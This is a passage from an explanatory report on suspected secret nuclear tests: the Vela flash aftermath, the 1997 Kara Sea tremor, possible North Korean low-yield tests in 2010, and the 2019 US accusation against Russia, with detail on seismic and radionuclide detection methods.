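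The administration therefore had good reasons to welcome a natural explanation. Leonard Weiss, a Senate staff member who argued that the flash was a test, recalled a senior State Department official telling him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept saying so. Press had also confined the panel to technical questions, so it did not consider who had a motive or a ship nearby. Garwin wrote that there was no apparent pressure on the panel and that he and the members he knew well would have resigned before slanting their findings. The administration's political interest in the answer is well documented, but Burr and Cohen cite no document in which anyone told the panel what to conclude.

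Claims that Israel was responsible continued. In February 1980 the American network CBS reported, based on an unpublished Israeli book and an Israeli politician, that the flash was an Israeli test with South African help. At about the same time Ruina passed on information pointing to Israel, reportedly from Anselm Yaron, an Israeli missile engineer visiting MIT. Officials judged the information speculative. On 27 February Carter wrote of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a weapon at sea near the southern end of South Africa. He didn't say which scientists he meant or what had persuaded them.

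### What is still secret

The most important document missing from the public record is the Naval Research Laboratory's report, which was still classified when Garwin asked to see it in 2019. When Burr and Cohen published their collection in 2016, the secret documents also included the DIA's June 1980 report, a February 1980 study for the CIA director, two large files in Carter's presidential library and sixteen documents in Smith's papers. The public has only a declassified version of the Ruina report, and Garwin complained in 2019 that the full text was still unavailable.

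## Why was the 1997 Kara Sea tremor suspected of being a Russian nuclear test?

Eighteen years after the Vela flash, American officials again suspected a secret nuclear test, and this time they took the accusation directly to the suspected government. On 16 August 1997 seismic stations in northern Europe and Russia recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test in October 1990. Two days later the CIA told policymakers that Russia had probably tested a bomb there. Its analysts had linked the tremor to suspicious work that happened to be under way at the test site. But the tremor had come from under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site, and the CIA dropped the charge in November.

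### From the alert to the retraction

Much of what outsiders know about the U.S. government's handling of the event comes from *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997), a front-page Washington Post report that relied heavily on unnamed officials. Satellite photographs of the test site showed equipment being lowered into the ground and diagnostic cables leading to nearby buildings. One intelligence analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for past Russian tests. On 14 August, the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which runs the secret American network for detecting nuclear tests, sent a plane to sample the air downwind, but the samples showed no trace of an explosion.

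The tremor occurred at 02:11 GMT on 16 August, a time of day that matched earlier Russian tests. About an hour later, computers at a prototype of the treaty's data centre, in Arlington, Virginia, placed it offshore. AFTAC passed the data to the CIA on 18 August, and about ten specialists from several agencies held an emergency meeting. They discarded the recordings from Russia and Sweden because they thought those sensors were not properly calibrated. They judged from the remaining data that the source was probably at sea but could have been at the test site.

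The alert that reached policymakers left out the uncertainty. It placed the event definitely at the test site and gave the coordinates of an earlier Russian test instead of the most probable location. Intelligence officials could not explain the error. One recipient said the alert conveyed "very high confidence that it was explosive".

On 20 August the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow made a similar complaint. The next day Frode Ringdal, the director of NORSAR, faxed Ralph Alewine, the head of the Pentagon's nuclear treaty office, to say he was quite confident the event was offshore and at least 100 kilometres from the site. The fax had been in Alewine's office for a week when the story leaked, according to *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997), a reconstruction by a Columbia University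 seismologist.

The Washington Times published the suspicion on 28 August. It quoted Alewine describing a "seismic event with explosive characteristics", a phrase from a statement that White House staff had prepared in case of a leak. Cerniello reported in *U.S. Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian Nuclear Test Site* that the Pentagon's spokesman used the same words that day and said the government had reached no conclusion.

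Russia denied the charge at once. Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister, called the tremor an ordinary earthquake and said that scientists at Novaya Zemlya were doing hydrodynamic experiments, which have no nuclear yield. But his ministry's spokesman told Kudrik (1997), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, that Russia was working on subcritical experiments but not at Novaya Zemlya. He also put the tremor at only 1 to 2 on the Richter scale.

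The American position changed slowly. Nilsen (1997) reported that an AFTAC study of 4 September placed the event about 130 kilometres south-east of the test site and called it most likely a small earthquake. The CIA-led committee also concluded in early September that the tremor was unconnected to the activity at the site. Yet in mid-October Robert Bell, who handled defence programmes at the National Security Council, still told The Washington Post that the event was "more likely than not explosive in nature". George Tenet, the CIA director, appointed four outside experts to review the matter, and the agency published their conclusions on 4 November.

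### Locating the tremor by arrival times

S waves travel more slowly than P waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. Van der Vink, Park and colleagues (1998), in *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty*, compare this to timing the thunder after a lightning flash and give a rule of thumb of 8 kilometres for each second of delay. At distances of about 1,000 kilometres, where the waves travel faster through rock below the crust, each second corresponds to closer to 10 kilometres.

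The delay at one station gives the distance to the source but not its direction, so the source could lie anywhere on a circle around the station. The station at Lahti in southern Finland, which the United States used to monitor Novaya Zemlya, is almost exactly as far from the test site as from the tremor's true source, so the delay there on 16 August 1997 looked nearly identical to the delay from the 1990 nuclear test. Van der Vink and colleagues think this similarity led analysts to place the tremor at the test site.

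Recordings from a station at Kevo in northern Finland, however, showed that the tremor did not come from the test site. In *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, a 1997 commentary in Nature, the Columbia University seismologists Richards and Kim reported that the delay at Kevo was about eight seconds longer for the tremor than for the 1990 explosion. The explosion was 1,048 kilometres from Kevo and the tremor 1,127 kilometres, so the two must have been at least 79 kilometres apart, whatever their directions from the station. A Los Alamos study, *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), added the delay at a station on Spitsbergen and put the source beneath the Kara Sea, over 100 kilometres south-east of the site.

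The CIA's specialists had made the tremor harder to locate by discarding data from some stations, including Norilsk in Siberia, east of the Kara Sea. With data only from stations to the west, in Norway and Finland, the area where the tremor might have started stretched far enough to include the test site.

The most useful station for the region, the ARCES array in northern Norway, was under repair after a power surge. It normally receives clear signals from Novaya Zemlya, and analysts could have compared the tremor with its recordings of Soviet tests there in 1988 and 1990. The nearby Kevo station had also recorded earlier tests, but it was not part of the IMS. Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues (1997), in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, describe how NORSAR and a Russian centre on the Kola Peninsula also collected data from the rest of the Finnish network and from an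 array at Apatity, in north-west Russia. Most of these recordings were in principle available almost immediately, but no one had set up a way to retrieve them quickly. The two groups' separate analyses gave very consistent results and confirmed "beyond doubt" that the source was in the Kara Sea.

Accounts differ on how clear it was at first that the tremor was at sea. Ringdal and colleagues wrote that the Arlington centre's initial analysis allowed for a location on land, though its automatic estimate was only a few tens of kilometres from their own best estimate. Richards and Kim found that error ellipses based on different models of the Earth's structure all lay entirely at sea. Either way, the published location was good within days.

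The first estimates of size were also too high. The Washington Times reported a yield of 100 to 1,000 tons, and the Arlington centre gave a magnitude of 3.9, averaged from two stations without correcting for local effects. Scandinavian stations record unusually strong waves from this region because the old, rigid rock in between absorbs little energy. Sykes compared the tremor with a nearby earthquake of known size, station by station, and got a magnitude of 3.25. Under the National Research Council's formula for Novaya Zemlya, a nuclear explosion of magnitude 3.9 would have a yield of about 290 tonnes, and one of magnitude 3.25 about 40 tonnes. Sykes's own estimate was 50 tons, too small for a useful test of a boosted weapon.

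### Evidence for an earthquake

Richards and Kim considered the location decisive because the water there is about 400 metres deep. They argued that a nuclear test there was not credible without other evidence, such as underwater sound, radioactivity or a huge drilling operation. The CIA searched its open and secret sources for all of these and found none.

The seismic waves also suggested an earthquake. At Kevo, the tremor's P waves were weaker relative to its S waves than in earlier nuclear explosions. The Los Alamos study found that above 4 hertz, the tremor's P/S ratio was similar to those of regional earthquakes and far from those of explosions.

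Seismologists could also compare the tremor with an earlier earthquake nearby. On 1 August 1986, while the Soviet Union was observing a moratorium on testing, a tremor east of the site had raised similar suspicions. Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall (1989), in *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya*, traced it to a depth of 24 kilometres, far deeper than anyone has drilled. Richards and Kim reported that comparing the 1997 and 1986 waveforms also pointed to an earthquake in 1997.

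NORSAR's analysts found a second tremor, of magnitude 2.6, from the same place a little more than four hours after the first. Recordings of it at Spitsbergen closely resembled those of the main event. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, but any aftershocks of a small explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. Some officials suggested that Russia had buried two bombs in the seabed and fired them four hours apart. Sykes counted this among several old, discredited evasion scenarios.

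### The panel's wording

The four outside experts were Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA; Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist; Roger Hagengruber of Sandia National Laboratory; and Eugene Herrin, a geophysicist at Southern Methodist University. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) reported their view that the tremor was "almost certainly not associated with the activities at Novaya Zemlya and was not nuclear". The seismic data, however, did not allow experts to "say with certainty" whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused it. The panel agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons at the site in mid-August.

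Many seismologists thought the refusal to say "earthquake" was unjustified. Sykes described a strong consensus among specialists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada. Herrin himself had told The Washington Post in October, "It's an earthquake." The Arms Control Association, which supported the treaty, complained in its editorial *Testing the CTB Regime* that the panel had left a misleading impression of what the monitors could do.

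The panel's caution had support from NORSAR's team, which had no stake in defending the CIA and had done more than anyone to locate the tremor. The team found the P/S ratio inconclusive. They could find no surface waves, which the other standard comparison requires, and could not determine the depth from their data. The depth of zero that The Washington Times had cited as evidence against an earthquake was a value analysts had set to make the calculation possible. The 1997 tremor was also too small for the kind of distant-station recordings that Marshall and colleagues had used to identify the 1986 earthquake. NORSAR's analysts would have liked to find several aftershocks, but they found only one in two weeks of records.

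These doubts lasted for years. Ringdal (1998) reported that his group still could not confidently classify the event. In *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination*, Ringdal and Kremenetskaya (1999) discussed the claim that P/S ratios had proved it was an earthquake, and stressed that small events in the region were hard to classify. In *Comparison of location procedures*, Schweitzer and Kennett (2002) reread all the available records, partly to check whether it could have been an underwater explosion.

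An earthquake is by far the most likely explanation, given the location, the aftershock and the lack of any sign of ships or drilling. The remaining doubt was whether the tremor came from a chemical explosion at sea. That would not have broken the test ban, so the panel could reasonably remain cautious about the cause while clearing Russia of the accusation. Sykes (2000) later argued in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* that such a blast would also have left a large peak in the wave spectrum, which no one saw.

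The CIA's statement added that the events showed how hard it is to identify weapons experiments or tests with very low yields. This is true of the work at the test site, which produced no detectable tremor, so seismology could not show whether its yield was zero or tiny, a question the United States returned to in 2019. The statement fits the Kara Sea tremor poorly, because seismic stations had located it well enough to rule out the test site.

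### How two facts became one suspicion

Preparations for a subcritical experiment look much like preparations for a nuclear test. In both, crews work underground, handle plutonium securely and lay cables to instruments, and satellite images cannot show whether the chain reaction will sustain itself. The photographs were therefore consistent with both a forbidden test and the permitted work that Russia described.

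The tremor seemed to settle what the activity at the test site was for. Harold Smith, a senior Pentagon official, told The Washington Post that the activity had left the intelligence agencies "leaning forward and spring-loaded". They were expecting a test when a seismic signal arrived from roughly the right direction, and they accepted a location that fitted. But the activity made a test more likely only if the tremor came from the site, and the discarded recordings would have shown whether it did.

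The tremor's coincidence with activity at the test site was less remarkable than it seemed. Sykes counted four small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya in the previous eleven years. At that rate, the chance of one is about 0.3 percent in any three days and about 9 percent in any three months. The longer period is more relevant because press reports described unusual activity at the site over several months. Anyone who monitors a busy test site for years should expect an earthquake to coincide with such activity eventually.

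In January 1996, officials had already linked activity at the site to a magnitude 2.4 tremor. That tremor was more than 200 kilometres away, and Sykes reports that further analysis identified it as an earthquake. An atomic energy official later admitted that Russia had carried out a hydrodynamic experiment at the site early that year, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*.

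A Russian analyst could have made the same mistake about the United States. American scientists carried out two subcritical experiments in Nevada in 1997, and on the day of the second, stations recorded four earthquakes at the test site.

### The fight over ratification

The leak came less than four weeks before President Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate on 23 September. A law restricting American nuclear tests also depended partly on Russia's continued restraint, so proof of a Russian test could have reopened the question of American testing. The day after the leak, Senator Jon Kyl, a Republican critic of the treaty, treated the alleged violation as fact and asked when the administration would get serious about it. The Russian Foreign Ministry suggested that the charge was linked to the Senate debate.

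Supporters drew the opposite lesson. Richards and Kim argued that stations able to locate a magnitude 3.5 event so easily could monitor the Russian site down to magnitude 3, or about 50 tonnes for a well-coupled explosion. But the government made that case harder to argue by cancelling a presentation of the evidence. The director of the Arlington centre was due to present its data to a scientific meeting on 25 September, including the judgement that the event was most likely an earthquake, but Defense Department officials objected. The official who withdrew the presentation said no one had vetted the paper in time, while others privately called the withdrawal censorship.

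Sykes believed that the leakers mainly wanted to discredit the treaty's verification. The timing fits, and the information the newspaper received was at least a week out of date, but no one has publicly identified the leakers or shown what they intended.

The dispute resumed in October 1999, days before the Senate rejected the treaty. The Washington Post reported that the CIA could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance, and that two events at Novaya Zemlya that September might have been nuclear explosions. Sykes replied that Norwegian monitoring would probably have detected anything above magnitude 1.84 on 23 September, one of the reported dates. An undetected explosion would have had a yield below about one tonne if it was well coupled to the surrounding rock, or 15 tonnes if it was muffled in a large cavity in hard rock.

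## Did North Korea carry out a small nuclear test in 2010?

In May 2010, four monitoring stations around North Korea detected fission products, but no seismic network reported an explosion. The Kara Sea tremor of 1997, by contrast, came without any radioactive traces. North Korea had announced nuclear tests in October 2006 and May 2009, and on 12 May 2010 its main newspaper claimed a success in nuclear fusion. In early 2012, Lars-Erik De Geer, the Swedish specialist who later reanalysed the Vela flash, argued that the fission products came from secret low-yield tests. Seismologists disputed this, and the question is still open.

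### What the stations recorded

The figures come from De Geer (2012), *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, and are in millibecquerels per cubic metre of air. One millibecquerel is one radioactive decay every thousand seconds.

| Station | Dates in May 2010 | Substance | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geojin, South Korea | 13 | xenon-135 and xenon-133 | 10.0 and 2.45 |
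| Takasaki, Japan | 15–19 | xenon-133 | 1.49 |
| Okinawa, Japan | 15–23 | barium-140 with lanthanum-140 | 0.082 (barium) |
| Ussuriysk, Russia | 15–19 | lanthanum-140 | 0.012 (converted to barium) |

Geojin is a South Korean national station just south of the border, and the other three belong to the IMS. Kim Seon-dong, a member of parliament for South Korea's ruling party, made the Geojin readings public. He said the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 there had stayed below 0.55 since 2007 and had suddenly jumped to about 4.1. Okinawa and Ussuriysk had never recorded barium-140 or lanthanum-140 before, and De Geer knew of only one later occasion, the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011.

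### How isotopes date a fission event

Xenon-135 has a half-life of 9.14 hours and xenon-133 one of 5.24 days. In a sealed sample of the two gases, the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 therefore halves about every 9.86 hours:

ratio after t hours = starting ratio × 2^(−t/9.86)

Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, used this to limit where a reactor leak could have come from. The highest ratio in reported reactor releases is about 70. Falling from 70 to the 4.1 seen at Geojin is a 17-fold drop, which takes 4.1 halvings, or about 40 hours. At a wind speed of 20 kilometres an hour, the gas would travel about 800 kilometres in that time.

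A reactor that has run for weeks gives a much lower ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133, between about 0.2 and 0.5, because xenon-133 builds up while xenon-135 decays or absorbs neutrons. A bomb makes all its fission products at once, so its ratio starts high. The ratio is also high in a reactor that has just started up, so a high ratio alone doesn't prove there was an explosion.

Dating an explosion by its xenon has another weakness. Most of the xenon forms after the explosion, from the decay of iodine, which comes from tellurium and antimony. If the gas escapes early and leaves these elements behind, its isotope ratio is far higher than if they stay together. The estimated date therefore depends on when the gas separated from them, which outsiders have to guess.

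Barium-140 gives a cleaner date. Fission produces xenon-140, which has a half-life of 13.6 seconds and turns into barium-140 within minutes. Barium-140 (half-life 12.75 days) then decays to lanthanum-140 (1.68 days). If xenon-140 escapes into the air, the barium it leaves there starts with almost no lanthanum, and the ratio of lanthanum activity to barium activity grows with time:

ratio after t days = 1.152 × (1 − e^(−0.359t))

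The ratio is 0.35 after one day, 0.59 after two, 0.88 after four and 1.06 after seven. After about a week it is too close to its limit of 1.152 to be useful for measuring elapsed time.

De Geer dated the first Okinawa sample to 06:00 UTC on 11 May, with a range covering all of 10 and 11 May. The result depends heavily on a 23 percent correction for the detector. Lanthanum-140 often emits two gamma rays together, and a detector so close to the filter can register them as one ray of higher energy, so it counts too little lanthanum. Without the correction, the earliest possible time would be more than three and a half days later.

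Barium-140 also helps to tell a bomb from a reactor, because its parent gas must reach the air within seconds. Reactor fuel would hold the gas longer, and an accident violent enough to free it should also release iodine and tellurium, which none of the stations detected. De Geer knew of two similar cases, in 1966 and 1971, when Swedish monitors collected dust unusually rich in barium-140 from shallow Soviet underground tests.

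### De Geer's first argument

De Geer concluded that an underground explosion on 11 May had released gas three times. The first release, within seconds, would account for the barium and lanthanum. Gas from the second, a day or two later, reached Geojin, and gas from the third reached Takasaki. Crews opening a test tunnel to collect instruments could have caused the later two releases.

The xenon at Geojin did not match what a single explosion would produce. Its isotope ratio was too high for gas that had stayed with its parent elements since 11 May, which suggested that the gas had separated early. But early gas should contain plenty of xenon-133m, a higher-energy form of xenon-133, and Geojin detected none. De Geer explained this by assuming that the cavity already held xenon-133 from an earlier test. The best fit had 45 times as much old xenon-133 as fresh, and it worked only if the bomb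 used uranium rather than plutonium.

He found some support for an earlier test. The North Korean newspaper had dated the country's reported fusion success to 15 April, the birthday of the state's founder, and Takasaki had recorded a pulse of xenon-133 starting on 20 April. But he had inferred this extra explosion mainly to explain one sample, and he called the scenario speculative.

Because seismic stations had detected no explosion, De Geer set an upper limit on each test's yield of 50 tonnes if the bomb was well coupled to the rock, or about 200 tonnes if a modest cavity muffled it. The news report that Scientific American reprinted as *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010* gave these limits as a range of 50 to 200 tonnes and said the isotopes suggested work on boosting. De Geer later complained that a press report had misrepresented him on both points, because distant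 measurements cannot reveal the full yield or whether fusion took place.

### The revised argument of 2013

A year later De Geer (2013), in *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea*, dropped the April test. He proposed instead that the melted rock around the explosion had trapped some of xenon's parent elements as it cooled. The decay chain to xenon-135 passes through tellurium within about a minute, while the chain to xenon-133 takes up to a few hours. If the rock solidifies in between, it traps much of the material that would become xenon-133 but little of what would become xenon-135. The remaining gas then has a high ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 and looks younger than it is.

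Without trapping, the Geojin sample implies an explosion on the morning of 12 May. With complete trapping, and rock that solidified 16 minutes after a uranium explosion or 11 minutes after a plutonium one, the date moves back to 17:10 on 11 May. That matches the best estimate from a new analysis of the barium and lanthanum, which had a spread of more than two days. Nobody measured the solidification time, so the agreement shows only that one test could have produced both signals.

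De Geer also reported cerium-141 in two of the Okinawa samples. Cerium-141 is a decay product of xenon-141, which has a half-life of only 1.73 seconds, and he argued that only a nuclear explosion could release enough of that gas before it decayed. He calculated that the gas had taken eight or nine seconds to reach the air. If the cerium is real, it is the best single piece of evidence for a bomb. However, the two signals were weak, at about two and three times their uncertainties. He also found them only when he rechecked spectra in which the laboratories had reported no cerium.

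A uranium bomb would have shown that North Korea could already enrich uranium or had obtained enriched uranium from someone else. De Geer thought uranium more likely, partly because a plutonium explosion should have produced xenon-133m very close to the level that Geojin could detect. But Wright used the ratio of barium to caesium to calculate an escape time of about 9 seconds for plutonium and 17 for uranium. De Geer's corresponding figures from cerium were 7.8 and 9.4 seconds, so the two methods agree better if the fuel was plutonium. The evidence on the fuel is inconclusive.

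### Following the wind

Wright, the Australian physicist who later worked with De Geer on the Vela flash, used a computer model that traces air movements from weather records to check whether the wind could have carried the material from North Korea. In the model, air leaving the known test site at 06:00 on 11 May passed almost directly over Okinawa when the station there recorded barium. Air leaving 36 hours later passed close to Geojin at the right time. When he ran the model backwards from the two stations, the paths crossed only near the test site. Such paths are typically off by 20 to 30 percent of the distance travelled, so the match supports an origin in north-eastern North Korea but is too imprecise to identify a tunnel.

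Gerhard Wotawa, an Austrian meteorologist, reached broadly the same result with different software and weather data. However, De Geer thought Wotawa's timing fitted Hagap, a suspected underground facility farther south, better than the known test site.

Wright also weakened part of De Geer's case. He found no path from North Korea to Takasaki, where xenon levels like those of May 2010 were fairly common, and concluded that most or all of the Takasaki signal came from another source. His model failed to reproduce the barium levels at Okinawa, which fell, levelled off for three days and rose again.

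The two models disagree about how much gas escaped. Wright needed a release of about 0.6 trillion becquerels of barium-140 to match the Okinawa measurements, or 0.3 percent of what a 200-tonne explosion would have produced by then. Wotawa's estimate was about eight times higher. De Geer equated that amount to the fission products from 3 tonnes of uranium yield or 9 tonnes of plutonium yield. If Wotawa's estimate is right, a test of 20 or 30 tonnes would have lost a large share of its xenon within ten seconds.

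### Reactors, laboratories and other sources

Wright tested many innocent explanations. Plants that make medical isotopes irradiate uranium for days and then dissolve it, and by then the xenon ratio is already below the one measured at Geojin. Ratios measured at the chimney of one such plant in Sydney were 0.004 to 0.072.

A power reactor that had just started up could explain the xenon ratio, but not easily the barium. To produce the Okinawa mixture, it would have had to leak about a minute after starting and lose a few percent to a few tens of percent of its short-lived xenon. Reactors start up regularly around the world, so if they leaked this way, monitors would often detect barium-140.

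The dates and winds rule out most individual sites. Air from Japan's Monju fast reactor did not reach Korea. The reactor restarted on 6 May, and several alarms sounded in the following days, which its operators called false. Air from South Korea's power reactors arrived at Okinawa about a day too early, and in Wright's fuller calculation, the plume from Uljin, the complex closest to Geojin, did not reach it. The best alternative was Bolshoi Kamen, a Russian naval base near Vladivostok that handles nuclear submarines. A leak there could have reached Okinawa on time if it began on 10 May, but the model plumes missed Geojin. Wright judged this explanation possible but unlikely.

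A laboratory accident would also make the amounts detected hard to explain. De Geer calculated that a burst in a small research reactor would have produced concentrations some 100,000 times too low to detect. Wotawa's estimate of the release implies about 10²¹ fissions, far more than in any known accident of this type apart from Chernobyl. De Geer also mentioned a nuclear test just across the border in China or Russia and a deliberate release near the stations to fool the monitors, but he thought both very unlikely.

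These arguments are strongest against the idea that one event explains every reading. Two unrelated leaks could have produced the Okinawa and Geojin signals separately, and Wright acknowledged that he could not completely exclude this. But the barium would still need an explanation, and nobody has identified a reactor or laboratory that released it.

### What the missing tremor implies

De Geer had assumed that an explosion of up to 50 tonnes could go undetected by foreign seismic stations. The Columbia University seismologists Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) argued in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions* that the limit near the test site was much lower. They searched the records of a station at Mudanjiang in north-eastern China, about 380 kilometres from the test site, for the five days De Geer had named, 14 to 16 April and 10 and 11 May.

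Seismologists looked for evidence of a test using template matching, also called waveform cross-correlation. Waves that travel from the same place to the same station pass through the same rock, so two explosions at one site leave recordings of similar shape, even if one is much weaker. The analyst takes a recording of a known explosion as a template and slides it along the station's continuous record. At each position, a computer multiplies the two traces point by point, adds up the products and divides by the overall strength of both traces. The resulting correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated noise. A long template can reveal a signal too weak to see, because the small agreements add up while the noise mostly cancels.

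The templates were 200-second recordings of the 2006 and 2009 tests in three directions of ground motion. As a trial, the team ran the 2006 template over the record from the day of the 2009 test. The coefficient reached 0.20 at the time of the explosion, nearly ten times the typical background. It never exceeded 0.07 in the five days examined in 2010. The two templates also gave their highest values at different times, whereas a real explosion should have matched both at once.

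Judging by the height of these chance peaks, the method could have missed an explosion of up to magnitude 1.15 on the April days and 1.39 on the May days. Magnitude 1.39 corresponds to about 0.15 tonnes with the formula the team took from Norwegian analysts, and to about 2.4 tonnes with a steeper relation that Wright derived from the two announced tests.

Schaff and colleagues set a limit of about one tonne near the test site. They checked this against ten chemical explosions of one to two tonnes that scientists set off in north-eastern China in 1998. Several were clearly visible at Mudanjiang, although a standard automatic detector missed five of them. Template matching should do better than that detector, but only close to the earlier tests. For the rest of North Korea, the team gave a limit of about magnitude 2, which Wright put at roughly 6 to 13 tonnes.

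The one-tonne detection limit applies to a well-coupled bomb. With the National Research Council's decoupling factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock, a test of 20 to 40 tonnes could have gone undetected. De Geer's revised estimate, from around one tonne to tens of tonnes, is within that limit. A 200-tonne test is much harder to hide. Wright calculated that it would reach magnitude 1.41 even with a decoupling factor of 70, right at the detection limit for the May days.

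A muffled nuclear test has leaked gas before. In 1965 the United States fired a small device called Tiny Tot in a granite cavity with a radius of 10 metres. According to Wright, the cavity weakened the seismic waves, but the size of the reduction is unpublished. Xenon and other gases began to escape from the shaft about 15 minutes after the explosion and kept leaking for almost 15 hours. The device rested against the rock instead of hanging in the middle of the cavity, so Tiny Tot is only a partial model for a test designed to be hidden.

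### The tremor of 12 May

In January 2015 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen published *Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test on 12 May 2010 in North Korea* in Seismological Research Letters. They reported an explosion at about 00:09 UTC on 12 May, nine minutes after the end of the period that Schaff and colleagues had searched. Richards (2015) explained in *Discussion of a claimed explosion on 12 May 2010 in North Korea* that Zhang and Wen had used data, unavailable to other researchers, from Chinese stations only 80 to 200 kilometres from the source. A second conference poster, *Open Seismic Data Supporting the Occurrence of an Event* (2015), described a search of public archives that also supported a tremor on that date.

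The tremor's timing was close to the isotope dates, but it didn't fit the North Korean announcement. In *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015), published on 38 North, a website about North Korea, Joel Wit and Sun Young Ahn noted that the first media report of the fusion claim came more than seven hours before the tremor. If the tremor was the test, the announcement could not have been about it. They also found satellite images of the site inconclusive.

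Kim, Richards and colleagues (2016) gave the main response to Zhang and Wen in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*. They agreed that a tremor had occurred, and placed it about 4 to 10 kilometres south-west of the 2009 test, but disagreed about its cause. They investigated the cause using the P/S ratio, which had also pointed to an earthquake in the Kara Sea.

To apply this test to so small an event, analysts first need training sets, which are groups of known explosions and known earthquakes that the same station has recorded. For each event in these sets, they measure the strength of the P and S waves at several frequencies and in all three directions of motion, and take the logarithm of each P/S ratio. They find the weighted sum of these logarithms that best separates the explosions from the earthquakes, a method called linear discrimination. They then calculate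 the same sum for the unknown event and see which group it falls in. A weak tremor may rise above the noise at only a few frequencies, so the choice of frequencies matters, and nearby stations help a great deal.

Kim and colleagues first used data from the Mudanjiang station, then added other stations within 400 kilometres of the test site. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Nukes or quakes?*, Richards said the added data showed an event that "was definitely earthquake-like". This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the explosion Zhang and Wen reported, because the method's reliability depends on its training sets, and a tiny muffled bomb might behave differently from the explosions in them.

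If the seismic event on 12 May was an earthquake, there is no seismic evidence for a test. The radioactive traces would still be unexplained, and there could still have been a muffled explosion on 11 May that was too weak for any station to detect.

### The official silence and the present state of the argument

Governments said little about the suspected tests. According to De Geer's 2013 paper, representatives of the US government and the CTBTO refused to comment on his first article. Schaff and colleagues knew of no analysis of the IMS seismic data for the suspected tests, and pointed out that a member state would have had to request a formal one. South Korean officials told the press in 2010 that their country could not be the source because the wind was blowing south.

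Independent opinion was divided from the start. Science & Global Security (2012), the journal that published De Geer's first paper, called his evidence potentially important. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, thought a secret test was a reasonable hypothesis but rejected the case for it on methodological grounds in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015). The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* judged the claim "not proven".

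The barium detected at Okinawa is difficult to explain without a nuclear explosion, and wind patterns point to North Korea as the source. But the case for a test rests on a few radioactive samples and on assumptions about how gas escaped from a tunnel that no outsider has seen. *Establishing the case for a May 2010 low-yield, unannounced nuclear test*, published in the Journal of Radioanalytical and Nuclear Chemistry in 2024, again argues for an explosion.

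South Korea may hold further evidence. Wind models suggest that xenon kept reaching Geojin after 13 May, and De Geer thinks a second sample could have been stronger than the published one. The second sample might have contained measurable xenon-133m, which would help date the gas and show whether the fuel was uranium or plutonium.

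## What was Russia accused of in 2019, and on what evidence?

In May 2019 the head of an American intelligence agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which forbids any self-sustaining nuclear explosion, however small. The United States published no tremor recording, gas sample or photograph to support the charge, so outside scientists had no evidence to examine, as they had in the Kara Sea and North Korean cases. American officials suspected that Russia was conducting small experiments in sealed containers on Novaya Zemlya. Such experiments would be too weak for distant stations to detect.

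### From "probably" to "has conducted"

Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then director of the DIA, spoke on 29 May at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, Heinrichs's *The Arms Control Landscape ft. DIA Lt. Gen. Robert P. Ashley, Jr*, he said Russia "probably is not adhering" to its testing moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. He added that Russia's approach to testing had helped it develop new warheads and manage its stockpile.

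Ashley made a weaker claim when the audience asked for details. Michael Gordon of The Wall Street Journal asked whether Russia had only set up its test site so that it could exceed zero yield, or was actually doing so. Ashley answered twice that he believed Russia had the capability. He also declined to say whether the suspected yields were equivalent to a few pounds of TNT or something larger.

Two officials on the next panel went further. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department said the Russians were "probably engaged in that sort of testing". Tim Morrison of the National Security Council spoke of "actions" rather than preparations.

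The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued a firmer statement on 13 June. *DIA Statement on Lt. Gen. Ashley's Remarks at Hudson Institute* (2019) gives the government's assessment that "Russia has conducted nuclear weapons tests that have created nuclear yield". The agency dropped the word "probably" but gave no dates, yields or level of confidence. The wording could describe either a few tiny tests in the late 1990s or a continuing programme.

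Readers disagreed about whose judgement the accusation was. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2019) took it as a finding of all the US intelligence agencies. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and is the best-known critic of the charge, thought the wording left that open. The DIA would not clarify whether it had new intelligence, and Kimball told the Russian state news agency TASS that he believed the DIA was reinterpreting old data.

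### The charge in the compliance reports

The State Department reports each year on whether other countries keep their arms control commitments. Its April 2019 report did not accuse Russia of breaking the test ban, according to Kimball's *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance* (2019). The accusation first appeared in a version issued that August. The wording below comes from Kimball's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (2020), Schneider's *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (2025) and, for the last row, the State Department (2025).

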